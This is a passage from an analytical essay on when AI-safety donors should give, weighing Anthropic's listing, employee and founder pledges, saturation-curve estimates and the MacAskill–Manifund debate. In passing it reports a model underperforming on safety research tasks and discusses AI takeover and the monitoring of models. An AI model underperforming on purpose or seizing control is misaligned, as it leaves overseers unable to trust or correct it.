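| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the listing price | None specified | Up to 29% of their shares become transferable around May 2027, and the rest by November 2027 |
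| Anthropic employees | $60 billion, estimated in May 2026 | None specified | Mostly after spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at the listing price | None specified | No timetable yet |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion in 2025, or $220 billion at a later valuation | Part of its grants for AI resilience, but no fixed share | $1 billion in grants in the year from March 2026 |

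The founders can give to any cause. KSL reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, at least one plans to donate to a savings programme for American children. Employees can also choose their own charities. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company matched early employees' donations at three to one, and that about half its staff take part in donation matching.

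Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund, if shareholders approve. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above an undisclosed baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic says its safety research will mostly stay inside the company, while the fund will allow other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for workers affected by AI. The fund won't pay for lobbying or political campaigns, so it is less likely to replace private donations to AI policy advocacy than its size suggests.

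The fund may spend slowly. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) explains that Anthropic will own the fund through a company instead of a charitable foundation, so the fund won't have to pay out a minimum amount each year or publish tax returns.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. In March 2026, it promised $1 billion in grants over the next year for health research, AI resilience, workers who lose their jobs to AI, and children's mental health (Klein, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*). Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that AI resilience overlaps with work his organization already funds (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Donors to that overlapping work have more reason to expect competition from other funders.

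Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made the best-known estimate of the total in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). She added $220 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees to get $370 billion. If these donors spend a tenth of that each year, their annual giving will be $37 billion. She thought it could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15% a year. It could be much lower if the companies did badly or the donors were cautious.

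Ransohoff called this "napkin math", and some of her inputs have changed. She assumed the founders owned about 13% of Anthropic, but Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put their stake at about 10%. Her estimate for employees may be too low. Anthropic says roughly a fifth of its shares, worth about $300 billion at the listing price, will go to public purposes. Subtracting the founders' pledge and the new fund leaves more than $100 billion for employees' donations and the company's matching gifts.

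The rate of spending is harder to predict than the size of the fortunes. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger says 10% a year is "not a crazy assumption", since these donors may move faster than earlier ones. The political theorist Rob Reich replies that wealthy Americans have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. He also warns about donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger says these accounts pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich notes that the average can be that high even if some people leave their money there for life.

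The gap between these rates could decide whether hedging works. Suppose safety donors now spend $400 million a year, a round number chosen only for illustration, and Ransohoff's $370 billion becomes available. The earlier saturation curve, with no displacement, gives these values of k:

| Share of new spending that goes to AI safety | Donors spend 1% a year | Donors spend 5% a year | Donors spend 10% a year |
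|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Waiting since December 2025 has a break-even of 0.23, so it would fail only if a fifth of the new spending went to AI safety and donors spent at least 5% a year. Berger expects historically large increases in AI safety giving, but other causes are competing for the same donors. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes proposals for spending tens of billions a year on areas such as vaccines.

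The new donors may also leave gaps within AI safety. Like David Manheim, Transformer expects little of the money from Anthropic shares to reach groups that want a pause, such as PauseAI. For independent testing, the problem is conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has said that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that wants to show its independence may prefer a smaller gift from someone who owns no Anthropic shares to a larger one from someone who does.

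## What can safety money do early that it cannot do later?

Some of what AI safety needs takes years to produce, however much anyone pays. Organisations have to find good staff and learn what works, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. People who favour giving early think a donor who waits for AI shares to rise may end up with plenty of money but too little worth spending it on.

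### Giving before Anthropic's donors

In December 2025, Kaufman argued for giving before Anthropic's staff did, partly because programmes take time to expand, as he had found when running a pandemic detection project. He therefore expected the work he most wanted to support to become limited more by capacity than by money.

In Kaufman's example, a charity's other income rises from $1 million to $10 million in a year. Its budget has to grow about eightfold if he gives his whole $200,000 in the first year, compared with about tenfold if he gives it all in the second. He told a commenter that smoother funding is usually much more valuable to a project.

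Kaufman acted on this view, and in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) he reports that he and his wife, who had been giving away half their income since 2014, gave 81% of it in 2025, or $142,488. To do this, they drew $72,000 from their ordinary savings while still putting about $51,600 into retirement accounts. He now thinks they should stop the retirement contributions as well.

He still expects new donors, and thinks that money spent now can help set up organisations to use their donations. But his main reason is that transformative AI is coming very quickly. If it goes very badly, long-term savings will be mostly useless, and if it goes very well, his family won't need them. Savings would improve their lives only if AI turned out not to matter much, which he considers increasingly unlikely. He gives about a 10% chance that by 2028 things will have gone so badly that he can't write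 a follow-up, though he warns readers not to put much weight on the number.

A commenter thought the chance was below 1% by mid-2028 and suggested moving the retirement money into AI shares. Kaufman declined, partly because he would need that money most if AI slowed down, when AI shares would probably do badly. His savings therefore protect his family if AI progress is slow, while his donations fund work now in case it is fast.

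### Building organisations that can use later money

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that organisations grow slowly because they have to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and earn the trust of their staff and of outsiders. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding new projects, was replying to the philosopher William MacAskill. He had distinguished ordinary donations from spending that helps donors give more, and more effectively, at a later critical moment, and thought the second kind would often look best. Manifund answered that ordinary donations often help in the same way, because they get new organisations started.

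A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an organisation can double its spending each year without wasting money, and other donors have more waiting for it than it can use. An extra dollar this year lets it use $2 more next year and $4 more the year after. If that $6 would otherwise have funded work half as good, the early dollar does 1 unit of good directly and adds another 3 by moving the other donors' money to better work. A dollar that arrives in the third year funds the weaker work and does only half a unit of good. The value ratio, k, is then 0.125, and even a fivefold rise in the donor's shares wouldn't make up for the delay.

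Most of that benefit disappears if the later money never comes. The early dollar may add nothing if another donor would have given it anyway, and it matters less if the organisation's growth depends on something other than last year's budget, such as how many experienced managers it can find.

A forum post that followed Kaufman's recommended preparing for more money by founding organisations and running pilot projects that could later use large sums well. It also recommended taking jobs in the field now, because experienced people may be scarce when the money arrives. It suggested spending more on compliance and on checking new staff for past misconduct, since a scandal would do more damage once wealthy new donors were watching. The author guessed that doubling a field's funding might make the next project only half as cost-effective, a steeper fall than on the earlier saturation curve.

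Charities outside AI safety are already making such preparations. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households through mobile phones, and KSL reports that GiveDirectly raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones. Donors who start giving next year will be able to reach more households because someone has already paid for the supply chain.

Early grants also give later donors work to judge. In a mid-2026 forum post, someone who works on AI safety communications and policy argues that new foundations will at first choose mostly from existing organisations. Small donors who start several different projects now may therefore influence where much larger sums go. The author suggests that large funders could pay a rebate to whoever first backed a successful project.

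But a large funder doesn't always need a small one to go first. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. When a project's leader is well known, a foundation can judge the person instead of the organisation. Early money probably makes more difference for founders whom large funders don't know.

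### Elections, laws and research in stages

Some opportunities to give have a fixed end date. American law limits what one person can give directly to a candidate, and the mid-2026 post puts the limit at $7,000. A hundred people can therefore give a candidate $700,000, while a billionaire acting alone can give only $7,000. Unused limits don't carry over to later elections, so an employee who becomes rich in 2027 can't make up for not giving in the 2026 midterms.

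There will be other elections, so the loss depends on how much the first one influences later ones. The post's author expected the 2026 campaigns to determine what candidates would say about AI in 2028, and thought people who set the terms of a debate early could achieve more with less money. That is plausible but hard to test. Giving early doesn't guarantee success, as Alex Bores's defeat showed.

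In September 2025, Daniel Eth and Ethan Perez pointed out on the forum LessWrong that large government programmes often begin as small ones. Social Security started modestly, and the limited Civil Rights Act of 1957 set precedents for the much stronger laws of 1964 and 1965. They hoped the American centre that tests AI models would grow in the same way, but so far its budget hasn't. An early law can give later campaigners something to build on, but they still have to secure the funding.

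Eth and Perez also expected donations to have less influence on policy once voters cared strongly about AI, because politicians would follow public opinion. The midterm votes against data centres offer some support for this. Relationships that advocates had already built could still be valuable, because a politician who suddenly has to write an AI law will look for experts they trust.

Research can also be hard to speed up with more money. Suppose a line of work needs four nine-month experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, so that the series takes three years. A donor who starts paying when only 18 months remain can fund many versions of the first two experiments, but nobody will reach the fourth unless AI systems make each experiment much faster. Early money has no such advantage for research that many teams can do independently at the same time.

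### Should shareholders sell and give straight away?

Eth and Perez argue that people who plan to donate some of their shares in AI laboratories should sell most of that portion and donate the proceeds now. They are somewhat confident in this conclusion and admit that their case is one-sided. They think it holds even if the shares grow much faster than the rest of the market.

They estimated that the AI safety community owned tens of billions of dollars but spent only hundreds of millions a year, including about $100 million on technical research. Only about $10 million a year went to influencing American policy, which they thought could easily rise tenfold or more. Public First alone later spent more than six times that $10 million on the midterms, though election campaigns differ from lobbying. Anyone who gave to policy work in autumn 2025 did give before much larger sums arrived.

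One commenter accepted most of this but thought donors would be wiser in a year. He had put money into a donor-advised fund, which can only give to tax-deductible charities, and later decided that the best opportunities were elsewhere. An example in the discussion, with invented numbers, shows how much such learning might be worth. Suppose $1 given to a donor's favourite project now does as much good as $1.70 given to it in a year. If the donor might find a better project by then, $1.40 that can go to any project may do as much good as $1.70 reserved for the original one. Waiting would then be better if the money earned more than 40% over the year, rather than more than 70%.

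Others replied that people learn mostly by trying things, so spending now also helps later donors learn what works. They learn most when the money funds new kinds of work, and may learn very little from another grant to a familiar programme.

By the 40% standard, Anthropic's shareholders should, in hindsight, have waited to give. After allowing for new shares, a share that staff could have sold in February 2026 was worth about 3.4 times as much at the listing price in November. Giving in February was better only if a dollar did more than 3.4 times as much good then as in November. Few grants have effects that can be measured precisely enough to tell whether it did.

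Most employees couldn't have followed the advice in full anyway. In 2025, Manifold's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a workaround in which an outside donor would pay cash to a charity chosen by an Anthropic employee and receive the financial benefit of the employee's shares in return. In its example, an employee wants to give $100,000 to MATS, which trains safety researchers, and contributes $25,000 of stock. As of April 2025, Anthropic wasn't very interested. The mid-2026 post suggested that employees could borrow against their future giving, but another forum writer said the employees' contracts ruled out loans secured on the shares.

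### What if the wealth had never arrived?

FTX is the main precedent for a fortune that disappeared before donors could give much of it away. In 2022 its charitable arm, the Future Fund, may have doubled the money available for AI safety, according to one forum commenter, and many people left their jobs to start new organisations. When the exchange collapsed a few months later, funding returned to its old level, but many more people were competing for it. The commenter guessed that hundreds of people might have made career sacrifices that they wouldn't have made without FTX.

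This is a serious warning to anyone who starts an organisation hoping that someone else's shares will pay for it later, but a weaker objection to giving one's own cash early. Suppose Anthropic's donors had never appeared in Kaufman's example, so that the charity received $1 million from other people each year. On the saturation curve, giving all $200,000 in the first year would have done about 3% less good than splitting it evenly. If the new donors had appeared, it would have done about 60% more good than splitting it. Ignoring investment returns, even an 8% chance that they would appear would have been enough to justify giving everything in the first year.

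The objection is an even weaker reason to hold AI shares, because Anthropic's shares would have lost their value in the same collapse that removed its donors.

Anthropic listed on the stock market about seven months before the prediction market's median date. Dickens had doubted, in the comments on Kaufman's post, that it would ever list. The shares can still fall before most employees are free to sell, so organisations that hire now because they expect donations next year are taking a risk.

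Expected money has failed to arrive before, even without a fraud. Another commenter had predicted that donors would become far more interested after 2023, when leading AI researchers and company executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but said this hadn't really happened. Someone else thought the growth was real but slow, and hidden by the loss of FTX's money.

### Will Anthropic's employees give as much as people hope?

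A commenter on Kaufman's post used made-up numbers to estimate what employees might give. If employees sympathetic to effective altruism owned $20 billion of shares, and three quarters of them gave away half, charities would receive $7.5 billion. Spread over 20 years, with interest, that would be roughly $500 million a year. A second commenter thought this was far too high, because almost nobody gives half, and guessed a total of between $250 million and $1 billion.

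The lower guess now looks much too small for what employees have set aside. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock, not counting the company's matching gifts. But even with the listing, it is still unclear how soon the money will reach charities, or which ones. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' separate pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. One forum user worried that busy employees would put off their decisions until it was too late for the money to matter.

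If donors gave slowly, early donors would face little competition for longer, and someone who missed December 2025 might still be early in 2027.

Anthropic matches employees' gifts only to tax-deductible charities, which can do only limited lobbying. Groups that mainly lobby may receive little of this money, so another donor's dollar could be as valuable to them after the shares are sold as before. The reason to give to these groups early is that laws and elections have deadlines. For a research charity that employees already like, the stronger reason to give early is that employees' money may soon cover its best projects.

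### Are there enough people to choose the grants?

A field can have plenty of money and still leave good projects unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. In a mid-2026 post, one forum writer estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were seriously evaluating AI safety grants, and said that good projects often waited three to six months for a decision.

More grantmakers may be hard to find. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post, said its organisation had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. The writer Scott Alexander recalled that when he asked why charities couldn't hire the many bright young people who wanted such jobs, Julian Hazell, who had written an earlier version of the post, told him that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, perhaps with six or more years of experience. If so, experienced grantmakers are another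 thing that money can't buy quickly. The post also said the field was short of people to found organisations, but that grantmakers could find more of them if they had time to search.

This shortage doesn't always favour early money. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team roughly tripled in size in a year, and its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team reported that each dollar did about as much good as before. On the saturation curve, that value would have fallen to about 42% of its earlier level. The team was judging its own work while trying to recruit, but its experience suggests that good projects had been waiting for someone to assess them. More grantmakers could therefore keep k fairly high for a while as the money grows.

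What a small donor can achieve by giving early depends on who chooses the grants. An early gift to a fund whose staff are already overloaded may only add to its unspent money. A donor who personally knows a good project can fund it within days. Donors could also pay to train new grantmakers before Anthropic's employees need their advice.

Large funders began to speed up before the listing. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It also says that most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from this year. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the adviser Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025. The figure on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026.

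These changes weaken the objection that foundations can't spend faster, but they also mean that some of the best early opportunities may have gone before Anthropic's shares reached the market. The listing added no grantmakers. If many employees start giving in spring 2027 and ask the same few advisers for help, applicants could again face longer waits for decisions, even on projects everyone agrees are worth funding.

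## Could safety money buy more after AI progress is obvious than before?

Early money has an advantage partly because researchers, managers and grantmakers take years to train. If AI systems could do their jobs, a donor could pay for the work of thousands of researchers at once without hiring people. A dollar given during an intelligence explosion, when AI speeds up its own development, might then do more good than a dollar given today, even with many more donors.

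### MacAskill's case for waiting

William MacAskill, a senior research fellow at Forethought, makes this argument in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, where he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss early-stage research. He thinks large donors should invest now and spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion.

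Part of his case is that donors who take transformative AI seriously will plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money, because in his view the market hasn't priced in what is coming. The top of that range is hard to reach with a company that is already huge. If Anthropic's value rose a hundredfold from its listing price, it would be worth $150 trillion, more than the whole world now produces in a year. A tenfold rise is easier to imagine, but a reader commenting on Manifund's reply to MacAskill doubted that anyone could count on such gains. If Nvidia's future profits were so obvious, the reader wrote, more people would already be buying its shares.

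MacAskill also rejects the idea that donors must spend everything before AGI arrives. Charities grow slowly today because good staff are hard to find, and he thinks AI that could fully replace human workers would remove this limit. Research and advice would also become cheap compared with things that AI can't easily multiply, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find what the Forethought summary calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". They could direct AI researchers to work on biodefence, information security or interpretability, and fund neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics and social choice theory (the study of how groups make decisions).

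He raises several doubts about his own case. New money may crowd out the donor's, a richer world may offer worse opportunities, and spending too much may attract grifters or distort the field. Donors may also lose interest in the cause while they wait. One remedy is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution limits what it can do. A donor with a 5% chance each year of abandoning the plan would have about a 14% chance of doing so within three years, which is a small loss compared with a tenfold gain, but about a 40% chance within ten years.

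MacAskill's most serious worry is that good philanthropy may depend on learning from a sequence of real events, which more thinking wouldn't speed up. For example, AI advisers could design a thousand versions of an audit law, but nobody would know how companies respond to a version until it had been in force for a while.

MacAskill considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that a small donor can put everything into the best projects available today. Someone with $20 billion can't, because by MacAskill's estimate the opportunities worth funding now total perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

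### Manifund's reply

Carol N posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026. According to the reply, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be more like 30–50%.

The Anthropic founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price. MacAskill's figure would be $5.6 billion of that, and Manifund's would be $34–56 billion. The founders can't sell most of their shares until about November 2027, so to reach Manifund's range by the end of 2029 they would have to give away $16–27 billion a year. That is at least eight times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on all causes in 2026. Although a single donor could follow Manifund's advice without much trouble, the new donors might run out of good projects if they all followed it.

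Manifund argues for giving soon mainly because it expects philanthropic funding to grow faster than AI investments. Many future donors already have their wealth in AI companies, so a rise in share prices will make all of them richer. Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half the total. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor will then provide only 1% of the total.

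The $100 billion figure is high. Berger's estimate in Asterisk was closer to $40 billion a year for all causes, with wide uncertainty. A tenfold rise would bring that to $400 billion. If 5% went to AI safety, other donors would be spending $20 billion a year on it, and the waiting donor's $10 billion would be a third of the total, well above 1%.

On the earlier saturation curve, with an exponent of 0.3, waiting can still do more good than giving now even if all of today's donors hold the same AI shares. If those shares rose tenfold, k would be 0.20, so a small donor's original dollar, now worth $10, would do twice as much good as before. Waiting would do less good only if new donors pushed total spending above about 27 times its original level. If the shares rose a hundredfold, total spending could reach about 720 times its original level before waiting did less good.

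Manifund's argument is therefore strongest before Anthropic's employees and founders start giving. After that, a further rise in AI stocks makes all donors richer, and a donor who still has money has less reason to hurry. Under Manifund's assumption, if all donors gained equally, each donor's share of the total would stay the same, and so would their impact.

Manifund argues that early grants help organisations get started and also give donors practice, which takes time no matter what AI can do. A commenter on the forum version added that physical projects, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building trial factories, also have long lead times.

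Manifund points to elections as evidence that large sums can do good now. It says campaigns will spend $20 billion on the 2026 races, and probably much more in 2028. A donor who waits for an intelligence explosion in 2029 will miss both. But the $20 billion covers every issue and party, so it doesn't show how much more a donor could usefully spend on AI. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, so it has a financial interest in donors giving now.

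### Would there still be anything left to influence?

In MacAskill's plan, a donor might let an aligned AI run a foundation. Manifund replies that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather people spend the money while they still have some power, and use AI for the many tasks it can already do.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection more harshly, in a passage that a commenter quoted under Manifund's reply. He thinks that by the time the money arrives, everyone will be dead or have lost control, or else things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. In both cases, he thinks, the best opportunities will be gone.

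This leaves out a third possibility, in which people are still in control, the outcome is uncertain and useful work lacks money. MacAskill's plan depends on such a period being fairly likely. If a donor expects a tenfold return but sees only a one-in-three chance of that period, a dollar spent then must do at least 30% as much good as a dollar spent today for waiting to be worthwhile. Dickens's guess of a 35% chance that donors would have time to spend most of their money gives nearly the same threshold.

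Carol N thinks the two men have a deeper disagreement. MacAskill believes that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so aiming for the best ones may matter more than preventing extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average surviving future is 20% as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.2% of the best future's value. Raising the average quality from 20% to 21% adds 0.8%, four times as much.

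A donor who accepts this has a reason to save, because it may become clearer during the intelligence explosion how to improve the long-term future. But much of the money would then go to causes other than preventing an AI takeover. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss challenges beyond takeover and how donors might spend money even after superintelligence exists. The argument is therefore weaker for someone who holds AI shares specifically to reduce the risk of takeover.

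MacAskill's earlier paper with Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also gives a reason not to leave everything until later. It describes a century of technological progress happening in a few years. This would bring new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies and races to claim resources in space, and force decisions that are hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these problems to future AI systems. If a country adopts bad rules for using AI in its police and army in the first year, cheap research in the second year may come too late to change them.

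### How much would cheap AI researchers help?

Suppose AI makes safety research 100 times cheaper. A dollar then buys 100 times as much work, but so does everybody else's dollar, and the field reaches weaker projects much sooner. On the saturation curve, the value of an extra dollar rises only about fourfold, since 100^0.3 ≈ 4. If total spending grows S times and research becomes A times cheaper for everyone,

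k = A^0.3 × S^(−0.7).

| Fall in the cost of research | k if spending grows 10 times | k if spending grows 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 10 times cheaper | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 100 times cheaper | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 1.58 | 0.51 |

A late dollar does more good than an early one only if k is above 1. If spending grew tenfold, that would require research to become more than 200 times cheaper. But a donor whose shares rise tenfold while they wait does more good by giving late if k is above 0.1, and a tenfold fall in research costs would be enough for that in both columns.

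Waiting looks far better if the donor learns to use AI researchers before other funders do. If research became 100 times cheaper for this donor alone, while total spending grew tenfold, each of the donor's dollars would do about 20 times as much good as before. MacAskill's bargains depend on this kind of head start and would disappear as other funders caught up.

The cost of research may also fall much less than the cost of thinking, because many safety experiments involve training or testing large models, which takes computing power. If researchers' pay and computing power each made up half of a project's cost, free AI researchers would only halve the total. On the curve, halving the cost raises the value of a dollar by 23%.

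It is also unclear whether AI will be as good at safety research as at other work. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. Two weeks earlier, Mowshowitz's *AI #194* had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

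One possible explanation is that a computer can check every line of a formal proof, while nobody has a comparable way to check that an AI system will stay safe in new situations. AI labour is easiest to buy in bulk when its results are easy to check. If an experienced person has to spend a day reviewing each AI-written safety paper, the shortage of experienced people remains. Even good results on a fixed list of problems, such as the ten target failures in Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, would not show whether AI can decide which problems are worth solving. A donor who relied on AI to choose the problems would also have to trust the system whose safety was in doubt.

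The laboratories themselves intend to use AI for safety research. According to a summary of 80,000 Hours' *It's Crunch Time*, an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, OpenAI's strategy is to use each generation of AI to align the next, and Google DeepMind's plan also includes AI-assisted alignment research. Donors would therefore probably add more by using AI to research subjects the laboratories have little reason to study, such as how to verify a treaty.

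Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, recommend planning for a world with abundant cognition, speeding up the most helpful uses of AI and getting ready to automate more work. A donor could do some of this now by paying people to write clear research questions, collect data and build tests that check whether an AI-written answer is right. Donors could then put later money to use as soon as AI was good enough to do the work.

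### Could an outside donor buy the best models and chips?

Anyone can pay to use the models that AI companies sell. During an intelligence explosion, though, the most capable models might still be unreleased. A company could earn more by using them to build their successors than by renting them to a charity.

This has already begun to some extent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a public exchange between Dario Amodei and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and safety rules with no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei disputed some of these complaints and listed points in Anthropic's defense, including its decision to delay its Mythos model.

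A donor's $1 billion is only 0.2% of Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals. Persuading a company to set aside computing power for safety could therefore achieve more than buying it. If Anthropic committed 1% of those deals to safety research, the commitment would be worth $5 billion. A $10 million campaign with a 1% chance of winning that commitment would secure $50 million of computing power on average, five times its cost. The 1% chance is invented, and a company might not keep its commitment, as OpenAI failed to keep its promise of computing power.

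Jensen Huang of Nvidia and his wife, Lori, already donate computing power to scientists and universities, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. Gifts like the Huangs' help researchers who can't afford chips, but leave them dependent on the AI industry.

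A donor could also reserve chips years in advance to protect against a sudden rise in price, but they would still need a good model to run on the chips, and a government might claim the chips in an emergency. The rough estimates in *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* also favour giving to safety nonprofits beforehand over saving for computing power.

### Clearer problems, more people and more willing officials

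A late donor knows more about what to fund, for the reason Ord gives in his argument about nearsightedness. Researchers in 2014 had to guess how dangerous AI would behave, while researchers after the Hugging Face attack could study a real case. If one project in five addressed a real problem before AI progress became obvious and three in five did afterwards, each dollar would do three times as much good, other things being equal.

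Obvious AI progress can also bring people into the field along with money. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, was founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It aimed to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January and have 30–100 by September 2027. The announcement suggested the institute to mathematicians wondering what AI had left for them to do. Few donors could have hired so many good mathematicians for AI safety when mathematical careers looked secure.

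Politicians may also be easier to persuade once AI progress is obvious. Suppose $1 million of good advocacy multiplies the odds that a law will pass by 1.1. If the law starts with a 2% chance, the money adds 0.2 percentage points. If it starts with a 50% chance, the money adds 2.4 points, twelve times as much. Late money for advocacy could therefore be worth more than early money, even after other donors arrive, as long as the result is still in doubt. At a 95% chance, the same $1 million would add only 0.4 points.

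Several laws had moved closer to that middle range by late 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the draft Great American AI Act, which would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed outside auditors. An aide to one of its sponsors said the final version would require companies to do whatever the auditors considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. In return, the bill would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. House Democrats signalled that they would oppose it, partly to deny Republicans a win before the midterms. The midterms have now passed, but the objection to overriding state laws remains.

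Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* reported that California Governor Gavin Newsom was considering a special session of the legislature on AI. Its author was most interested in a cap on the speed of automated AI research, but Newsom's plan mentioned this only as a vague future possibility. Mowshowitz also noted senators calling for action on AI in late November. None of this is law yet, and politicians who are ready to act may listen to AI companies as much as to safety advocates. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law.

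Donors who give political money late also need organisations that can use it. Before Anthropic's listing, Leicht warned in *The Flood* that only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington could spend the coming donations. He argued that sending the money through so few groups would alarm opponents and invite a backlash. Heavy spending by the industry, he wrote, had already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. He wanted donors to build a wider range of groups first, which again means spending some money early.

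### Secrecy and haste

Clearer problems help outsiders only if outsiders can see them. In autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) published articles on a heavily discussed, partly redacted report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do; on new contract terms restricting what AI company staff may say; and on OpenAI's dismissal of three people who were working on how to monitor its models. If the most important evidence stays inside companies, a late donor may know that AI is dangerous without knowing which research would help.

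AI companies do sometimes give outsiders access. The nonprofit Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. When the breach happened, Redwood already had researchers able to investigate it. A donor who had waited for such an event could have offered money the next day, but would have needed much longer to build a team that OpenAI and the public would trust.

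Haste also causes problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the funding platform Lightcone Commons, thinks most philanthropists fail to give their money away well. In Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Habryka says that applicants have reasons to oversell themselves, that many of the most effective grants are small, and that building a foundation takes years. His platform lets donors share evaluators and split the cost of projects they all like, for a total fee of 5%. Its first round was expected to give out about $20 million, and at that size it would need 50 rounds to distribute $1 billion.

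There may be very little time before an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz reported in November that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's main scenario now had it in 2027. If that is right, MacAskill's reasoning would support spending far more than 5% before the end of 2029, because the explosion would fall inside that period. But Anthropic's founders might still be waiting to sell when it began. Mowshowitz thought many people had changed their forecasts too much, and told readers to also be prepared for 2029 to look mostly normal.

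### Money that doesn't depend on AI companies

If most new donors own AI shares, donors with no stake in AI companies will provide a smaller share of safety funding. Suppose safety spending rises from $400 million to $2 billion a year, but donors with no stake still give $200 million. Their share falls from half to a tenth. Some work can be credibly funded only by these donors, so the new money doesn't compete with theirs. For that work, k stays at 1, or is higher if the need for it has grown.

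Checking AI companies is the clearest example, because money from their employees creates a conflict of interest. If an organisation published how much of its money comes from people with a stake in AI companies, readers could judge its work better, but this wouldn't replace the missing independent money.

A hedger doesn't automatically provide such money. Someone who holds AI shares until recognition has the same conflict of interest as an AI company's employees during that time. Selling all the shares before giving removes the direct financial interest but also ends the hedge. A donor who wants to fund investigations of AI companies throughout the period would do better to keep that part of the money in other assets.

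The other danger is a crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said they would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the established funders Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could cut many safety groups' income at once.

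Keeping money in other assets might not fully protect a donor. Some Anthropic employees think a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, and ordinary shares with it. A crash might also mean that dangerous AI was further away, but Chen noted that the crash could instead come from the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. Dangerous AI might then be as close as before, with much less money to make it safe.

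Some independent money is scarce for legal reasons. Astral Codex Ten notes that candidates and some partisan groups can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. Growth in large foundations does little to meet that need, so a small donor's gift can still be valuable after AI progress is obvious.

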